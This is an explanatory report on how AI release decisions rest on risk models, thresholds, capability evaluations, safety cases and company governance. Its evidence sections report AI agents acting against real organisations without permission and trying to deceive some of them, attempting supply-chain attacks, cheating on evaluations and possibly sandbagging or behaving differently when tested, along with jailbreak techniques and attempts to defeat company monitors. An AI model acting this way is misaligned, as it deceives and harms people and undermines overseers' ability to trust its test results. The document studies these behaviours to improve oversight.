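In the main example, the probability that the technology is dangerous, μ, starts at 20%. If it is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors using the technology get stuck with it, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Sectors with the least to lose adopt first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies a longer wait because a more capable technology does more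 damage in a disaster, while a short delay only slightly reduces its very large long-term benefits. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies earlier adoption. The delays are also long because learning is slow. Twenty years without a disaster lower μ only from 20% to about 8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not they use the technology. If people learn mostly by using it, a long delay would also hold back the knowledge that could justify ending the delay. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and leave it to future work. They also assume that society survives the disaster, so their model fits mass unemployment or disinformation better than extinction. The model does support one practical rule for both kinds of disaster, which is to be most cautious where adoption cannot be reversed.

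Jones (2023) assumes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds that multiple.

At a risk of 1% a year the ratio is 10, so people should use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If their wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. At a risk of 2% a year the ratio is only 5, and they should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". No one can currently tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, which makes the result more troubling for anyone who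 hopes to calculate a standard.

The answer is just as sensitive to how people value wealth. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than logarithmically, as many economists assume, the limit in the 1% case is four and a half years of use, with a total risk of 4%. A second model keeps this assumption about wealth, but AI poses a single risk when it is adopted. People should then accept a risk of up to 4.9% if AI only makes them richer, but up to 29% if it also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones does not model delay, though he notes that it may be best to wait while safety work reduces the risk. In his 2025 paper, he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

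The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from longer lives further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without better medicine. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He generally favours moving fast until such a system is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment. In his introduction to the paper's online version, he concedes that he has left out the aim of minimising existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (writing as Haggstrom) finds the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Much of this disagreement is about whether people who have not yet been born should count, which no test of an AI system will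 settle. If a body that uses a cost-benefit rule does not openly choose a position on this question, its analysts will choose one for it.

Gan's model is closer to what a regulator might try. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Gan borrows the AI Futures Project's assumptions, including 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under these assumptions, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times, and each halving would take 2.9 months even if the company did nothing else.

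That makes at least 17 months of safety research out of a total of 30. If the research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could fulfil both promises. Spending the first year entirely on safety and then following the original development path a year late works if productivity is at least 69% of what Gan assumes. At 69%, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Risk can therefore build up to 8% even if a company never exceeds a monthly ceiling. Gan assumes that the company obeys the rules, and does not model the rival's behaviour.

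### Thresholds fixed in advance

Because these calculations depend heavily on guesses, institutions usually use simpler rules. One is to decide what is unacceptable before anyone knows how the next system will perform. Koessler and colleagues recommend starting with the risk that society will accept and working back to a capability that testers can recognise. Suppose a regulator will tolerate an extra 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that shuts down a national power grid, and expects 20 groups a year to attempt one with a model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. Specialists would estimate what level of hacking ability is likely to give that much help, and set the capability threshold somewhat lower as a margin for error.

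The estimates in such a chain are rough, so Koessler and colleagues want them to help set the capability thresholds but not to be the only basis for them. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on those thresholds. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies.

A fixed threshold can block too much if it is based on what a model could conceivably do. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. A model might cross such a threshold even though few people want to misuse it and defences are good. This is a minor problem if the developer only has to add safeguards, but a much more serious one if the model is banned. Thresholds also become outdated as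 defences improve, so a sensible rule needs some way to raise them.

That same flexibility lets a company loosen its rules when they become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. The grades measure what companies wrote down, and a company may act better or worse than its documents, but outsiders cannot hold it to a promise as vague as acting "as appropriate".

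Legal penalties may make the wording vaguer still. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can lower its exposure by promising less. A company would find it harder to loosen a threshold quietly if it had to publish each change with its reasons and could not apply the change to the model that prompted it. A company that cannot move the threshold may still be tempted to lower its estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to bring in outside assessors.

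### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines whether a developer may deploy a system when the evidence about its safety is inconclusive. The developer may go ahead if critics have to show that the system is dangerous, but must wait if it has to show that the system is safe. Evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive, so who bears the burden can matter more than exactly where a threshold is set.

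How strong the proof should be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let q be the chance that a system is dangerous, H the harm from releasing it if it is, and B the benefit lost by blocking it if it is safe. Release is worthwhile if

q × H < (1 − q) × B.

If the possible harm H and the benefit B are both $10 billion, reviewers should approve any system that is more likely safe than dangerous. If H is $10 trillion and B is still $10 billion, they should approve it only if q, the probability that it is dangerous, is below about 0.1%. When the possible harm is far greater than the benefit, the developer should therefore have to prove that the system is safe. The developer also has the best access to the system and its test results. It can present the proof as a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

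If reviewers took this burden literally, they would approve nothing, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose system is safe in every use. They can make the burden workable by applying it only above a capability threshold and asking for proof about a stated use and a stated harm. Even then, strict rules may discourage work that they do not forbid. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. A regulator that tracked only accidents would miss the loss of implants that were never developed.

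The burden of proof can also shift back without anyone changing the rule. Under deadline pressure, reviewers may start to accept "we found no sign of danger" as if it meant "we have shown that it is safe". OpenAI made much the same mistake in July 2026, when it treated the repair of one fault as enough to resume testing. The two claims are close only if the tests are good at catching dangerous systems. Suppose reviewers think there is a 2% chance that a system is dangerous, and the tests would catch a dangerous system half the time. A clean result lowers that chance only to about 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, the tests would have to catch about 95% of dangerous systems. Reviewers should therefore ask for the tests' detection rate along with their results.

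### Stricter rules for irreversible steps

A third rule is to set a higher standard for steps that can't be reversed. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. Dutch nuclear guidance lowers the permitted probability of an accident a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. The yearly limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths.

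Extending that formula to 8 billion deaths, which its designers never intended, would give a limit of less than 2 in 100 billion trillion a year. No developer could show that its system met this limit, and probably no existing technology could be shown to meet it either. For extinction, a rule about evidence and procedure is therefore more useful than a numerical limit. One such rule would require a developer to offer a model as a hosted service for a trial period before publishing its weights. Rules of this kind also delay safe models, and the deaths of patients whom those models could have saved are as irreversible as any accident, so the rules should cover only a few steps.

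Developers can get round such rules by dividing a large step into small ones. Each extension of access may look reversible, until so many hospitals and companies depend on the system that switching it off would do serious harm. A numerical risk limit has the same weakness if it applies to each release separately, because a developer can stay within it every time while the total risk keeps growing. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. An AI regulator could likewise give each developer a yearly allowance for the combined risk of everything it runs, including systems in internal use. Every new release would use up part of the allowance, and a developer with none left would have to make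 an existing system safer or withdraw it before adding another.

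## Producing the evidence for a decision

A standard is useful only if someone can check whether a system meets it. Researchers supply five main kinds of evidence, each used to answer a different question.

| Kind of research | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Can the model carry out a dangerous task under test conditions? | Whether anyone will use it that way, and how much harm would follow |
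| Safeguard test | Can a determined attacker, or the model itself, get past the protections? | Methods of attack that the testers did not try |
| Safety case | Do the developer's reasons add up to the conclusion that a stated use is safe enough? | Hazards that the argument leaves out |
| Forecast | What will models be able to do by a given date? | Sudden jumps, and abilities that nobody measures |
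| Incident investigation | What went wrong in a real case, and why? | How many similar failures nobody noticed |

### Capability evaluations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network whose designers had planted a way in. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

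AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has no deliberately planted way in. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models on the range with their safeguards against hacking turned off, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

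| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

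Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The test therefore does not show whether they could have got in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The finding is still serious, because human attackers often gain a foothold with a stolen password or a fraudulent email.

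Zero Energy also had automatic defences but no security staff watching it, so nobody knows whether the models would have escaped notice on a live network. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network, since a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would succeed in all twelve less than 5% of the time. But all the runs were on a single network, and companies' networks differ a great deal.

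AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can do at least this much. The same is true of every capability evaluation, because a model that fails a test may still have an ability that the testers did not bring out. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers often give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with more time or different instructions.

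A model's ability is still only a proxy for its risk, and little research connects the two. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies seldom study how much a model helps people do dangerous things, including hacking, and that tests with a representative number of human participants are rare. Such studies are slow and expensive. Without them, reviewers who know that a model can take over a network for $168 still have to guess how much it would add to what criminals can already do.

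### Tests of safeguards

AISI had turned the safeguards off, so its result does not describe the public version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on help with hacking, and offers a more permissive version to vetted security workers, whom it continues to monitor. A release decision depends on whether those limits hold, which requires a different test.

In a safeguard test, specialists act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that had survived every known attack in January could therefore fail in February, even if neither it nor the model had changed. Safeguard test results go out of date quickly, so a decision that relies on them needs a date for retesting.

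Testers can make their results more useful by reporting how much effort an attack took. "We failed to break it" may mean only that two people tried for an afternoon. If reviewers know that a skilled team needed 300 hours to find a jailbreak, and that the developer can usually detect and close one within a day, they can judge whether an attacker would find the effort worthwhile.

If a model's weights are open, the safeguard also has to withstand deliberate attempts to remove it. In October 2026, AISI examined one approach, leaving dangerous material out of a biological model's training data. It found the method effective for protein models, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. That weakness matters less for a hosted service, where the developer controls further training.

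Other safeguard tests treat the model as the possible attacker. AISI and METR have both tried to defeat the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents. These tests show whether a running monitor can catch bad behaviour. OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning were not running during the break-ins of July 2026, so reviewers also need evidence that staff use the protections.

### Safety cases

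A developer still has to explain why its test results justify a decision. A safety case, as AISI defines it, provides that explanation for a particular training or deployment context. One of the simplest kinds is an inability argument, which holds that a model cannot cause a certain harm because it lacks the skill. In 2024, AISI published a template for applying this argument to hacking.

Suppose a company wants to release a small model that writes spreadsheet formulas for accountants. Its claim is that the release will not enable anyone to break into a company network who could not already do so. The argument might have four steps:

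| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot break into a weakly defended network | It failed in all 60 attempts on a test network | A success rate of up to 5% would be consistent with this result |
| The testers brought out its full ability | A second team with better tools and ten times the computing power did no better | Users may find better methods after release |
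| The model was not failing on purpose | Reviewers found no sign of it in the model's written reasoning | The reasoning may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour |
| Real networks are at least as hard to enter | Consultants compared the test network with those of 20 clients | Some small firms have weaker defences |

The first doubt is more serious than it sounds, because a 5% success rate would mean 50 break-ins if 1,000 people each tried once. The company could reduce this doubt by running more attempts, and the last doubt by surveying more firms.

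The argument also has a gap that none of the four doubts covers. The claim is about what people could do with the model, but the evidence comes from the model working alone. An amateur using the model might succeed where neither would alone. A careful reader can spot this gap because the company has written down each step, but a busy one may see evidence beside each of the four steps and approve the release.

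Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases in general cannot rule out hazards nobody has thought of, and may give false confidence. This has happened in aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the crucial dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that a type of aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

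Defenders reply that safety cases are not meant to prove that a system is safe in general. AISI's definition limits each one to a stated context, and AISI presents them as a complement to testing. It also argues that they help developers carry out the plans in their safety frameworks. Anyone who approves a system relies on some argument for its safety, and an unwritten argument can have the same gaps, but critics cannot examine it. After the Nimrod disaster, Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers.

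The reply argues convincingly that developers should write safety cases, but it doesn't justify approving a system just because its safety case is complete. A decision body can guard against false confidence by assigning someone to attack the case and by asking the developer to state which future findings would make it withdraw the claim.

Inability arguments are also becoming unavailable where people need them most. After the Zero Energy result, OpenAI cannot argue that its Astra models lack the skill to take over a well-defended network, so it has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from using that skill. AISI published an example safety case for safeguards in 2025, but evidence about safeguards goes out of date whenever someone invents a new attack.

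### Forecasts of capability

Capability evaluations describe existing models, but decision bodies also need to anticipate what future models will be able to do, so that they have tests and rules ready in time. The best-known measure of the trend in capabilities is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may itself take more or less than two hours.

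METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out how its researchers calculate the figure:

1. They pay professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long the successful ones take.
2. They have the model attempt every task six times, about 1,000 runs in all.
3. They check the runs for cheating, first with software and then by hand.
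4. They fit a curve to the results that gives the chance of success for each length of task, and read off the length at which the chance is 50%.

With t as the time a person needs, h as the model's 50% horizon and b as a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

When a task's length t equals the horizon h, the model has a one-half chance of completing it. If b is 1, for example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 7 hours and 20% of those that take 108 hours. A model can therefore complete some tasks much longer than its horizon, and an attacker who needs only one success might accept a 20% chance.

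Trying again does not always help, however. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, the only group where repeated attempts would have helped.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, but on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. In January, METR (2026) had estimated that the doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days, which is less than a fourfold increase in a year.

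The same work reports that ability is getting harder to measure. METR found in January that the latest models still failed few of its tasks. By May it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then used. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this measurement problem affected the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of doubling, the two ends of that range are more than a year of progress apart.

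Longer tasks restore some precision but are expensive. A 27-hour task takes a professional more than three working days, and METR needs several successful attempts to get a good average. Cotra notes that researchers have only estimated how long a person would take on many of the longest tasks.

Some important work also has no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff judge them. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Someone who saw only the coding results would overestimate how much of a researcher's job AI can do. However, the models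 were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too, so these failures may not last long.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does, so nobody can say how much better one model is than another. This is a good reason not to treat a doubled horizon as a doubled danger. Decision bodies can still use horizons to estimate when models will be able to do a particular kind of task, provided they choose the task for its connection to harm.

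Past forecasts of these trends have often been too low. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Cotra's record is more mixed. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours, measured on different tasks, is close to her original prediction.

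The trend could also speed up if AI does more of the work of improving AI. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that progress was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

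Forecasts can also inform how long a developer can usefully wait before its rivals catch up. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warned that the shorter gap can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A decision body that counts on a six-month lead should therefore also plan for the possibility that the lead is only three months.

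### Incident investigations

Investigating real incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In 2026, during a routine AISI hacking test, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organisations without permission and tried to deceive some of them, according to Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026). AISI published its account of the incident on 4 August and later reported changes to the security of its test environment.

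Its researchers also investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people then install. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Unlike a single incident, simulations can give reviewers a rate to compare between models.

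An incident also reveals little about how many others went unnoticed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found four break-ins, a rate of about 1 in 35,000, but that rate doesn't include any the search missed. Records outside the companies are much less complete. Ziosi and colleagues report that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary contributions and are not compatible with each other. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In aviation, near misses are valuable because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

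### Why a clean result is weak evidence of safety

A model can often work out that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently. AISI tested an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. A model that can do this could also hide an ability or behave unusually well until the test is over.

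Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and they have some ways to look for it. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating. But the method fails if a model's written reasoning leaves out its real motives. AISI tried ten detection methods in a game in which one team trained some models to underperform and another team tried to identify them, but the second team could not do so reliably.

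Cheating also distorts results, and AISI found it in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds the answer key may seem more capable than it is, and evaluators can't tell from its score whether it could have done the task without cheating.

Tests also become too easy. The cyber range Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. If hacking ability grows as fast as METR's time horizons, it increases about 2.6-fold in those five months. Once a model passes every test, testers know the minimum it can do but not whether it has reached the next threshold.

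A hard test that the model fails is not much more reassuring. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the challenges Irregular rated Easy, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. The same model later took over Zero Energy in every completed run, so its failure on the Elite challenges did not show that the strongest targets were safe. The two tests used different targets, so their results do not contradict each other. But Irregular's results already gave a reason for caution, because the model did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which shows that what people find difficult is an unreliable guide to how well a model will do.

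Testers rarely have enough time. A METR time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it on 17 November. Four days were enough to find an ability that the model displayed in every run, but would not be enough to find a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 tasks or only after weeks of work.

### Evidence that can change a decision

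Before anyone runs a test, reviewers should ask what they would do after each possible result. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that a system is dangerous, and they may approve it only if the chance is below 1%. If a test would catch 60% of dangerous systems, even a clean result leaves the chance at about 2%, so they will refuse approval whatever the test finds and however carefully it is run.

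A second test with the same detection rate would lower the chance to about 0.8%, low enough for approval, but only if it does not miss the same systems as the first. If a dangerous model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, the second clean result adds nothing. Reviewers therefore learn more from evidence with different weaknesses, such as records of how a model behaved in limited real use, than from another test of the same kind.

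OpenAI's early tests of Astra led the company to expand its testing of safeguards and security controls before deployment. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the company's top hacking threshold, and its rule treated that inconclusive result as a reason to act. "Critical" covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

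AISI's published findings contributed less to the original decision. They support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but OpenAI had already assigned that rating when it launched the model, two weeks before AISI published its findings. They can still affect later decisions, such as whether OpenAI loosens its safeguards or another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. An incident report can also affect these decisions if it contradicts a step in a safety case that people still rely on.

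Above all, decision bodies lack research on how well the tests themselves work. They have many scores for models but very few figures for how often a test misses a dangerous one. Researchers can estimate this by building models with known hidden flaws and seeing whether testers find them, as AISI did in its sandbagging game. Researchers also need to follow systems after release. Ziosi and colleagues note that established standards for risk analysis call for comparing predictions with what happened, while AI companies disclose little about how people use their models. A decision body could require each developer to record, before release, which misuse and failures it expects and how often, and to publish a year later how those predictions compared with what happened. After a few dozen releases, reviewers would begin to know how far to trust a clean test result for common kinds of harm. They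 would have no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, and would have to rely on tests with planted flaws and on near misses.

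## Giving someone inside the company the power to refuse

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has the main say on whether the evidence about a new model is good enough. Google DeepMind leaves that decision to internal councils. Others can advise and some can overrule, but few both know the model well and are independent of the executives who want to release it.

### Who decides at the three companies

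The arrangements below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it | Staff report on the model's capabilities and its safeguards | Staff write a safety case for each dangerous level of capability reached |
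| Who recommends | No separate body | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders | Not specified |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | Councils such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who can overrule | The board, though the policy gives it a vote in only one case | The board | Not specified |

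Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below, about their decision only after making it. The officer also approves individual decisions to develop or deploy a model. Anthropic has no published rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, and the policy does not stop a chief executive from replacing the officer.

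The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report themselves if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other developers create anyway. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, notes that the reports let Anthropic signal that the industry's overall risk is unacceptable even when it decides to proceed. The extra vote is a sensible check on an argument that is convenient for the company. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role, so executives could avoid the vote by making their case in other terms.

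OpenAI's advisers have less security. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so the group can't "filibuster" a decision. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out that the framework doesn't name the members.

### The trust and the committee

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the original plan, under which five trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years (by 2027). In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Outside the marginal-risk case, the trust has no direct vote on a deployment. Its larger power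 is indirect, because directors it has elected could replace the chief executive.

Shareholders can limit that power. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of them could change the trust without the trustees' consent. This may matter more if the company lists its shares. Rosenbacke and colleagues reported in October 2026 that it was preparing to do so.

In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into a board oversight committee with the more direct power to delay launches, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee.

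OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, places the committee under the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025 that the committee could halt a release even if the model met OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter told the Associated Press the following month that the committee could request delays. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release, so outsiders do not know whether the power works.

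### A power that did not hold

OpenAI's board had an even greater power, which it used on 17 November 2023 to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale, which the crisis put at risk. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal but then signed the letter. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

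The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, so it was not a test of a safety veto. The dismissal did show that a board can have a clear legal right to overrule a chief executive and still be unable to do so, because the company depends on people who are free to leave. The directors made their position worse by giving staff almost no explanation.

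Dismissing the chief executive is also far too drastic a response to most disagreements about a model. Employees who would resign over the loss of a popular leader might well accept a two-week delay with published reasons. A committee that can delay a single release may therefore have more usable power than one that can only replace management, and the same reasoning applies to Anthropic's trust.

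### What the published frameworks leave out

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks, including how clearly each one set out such powers. They backed their 780 scores with quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements. Their governance criteria covered decision-making, advice and challenge, audits, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and openness.

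The median score for governance was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75% on governance and 54% overall. Governance had the largest gap between what companies typically promised and what at least one of them had already promised. This gap should also be among the easiest to close, because measures such as appointing an auditor require no new science.

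Of the 12 companies, only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Three others scored 25% and the rest scored zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores involve judgment and measure whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic, for example, scored 75% for documenting the officer's role, even though the officer has to share the decision with the chief executive. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the grading.

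### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

The hardest test of OpenAI's framework came in August 2026, with Astra. For a model with "Critical" hacking ability, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

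Events moved quickly:

- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.
- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold and that it would revise the framework.
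- On 28 August it restarted the large run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the rating and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.
- On 3 September it began the release with a limited set of organisations, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities.

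Whether this counts as a halt depends on how one reads the rule. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written a Critical standard, but it let some training and evaluation continue under the new controls. On a more generous reading, the requirements it announced on 7 August were the new standard, so it had to stop only the work that fell short. The three announcements don't show which reading OpenAI used. On either reading, OpenAI wrote the standard, applied it and judged its own compliance.

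It did so without first revising the framework. The 1 September announcement still linked to OpenAI's page about the April 2025 version. The Astra decision depended on how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. An early critic of the April 2025 version had complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not stated this.

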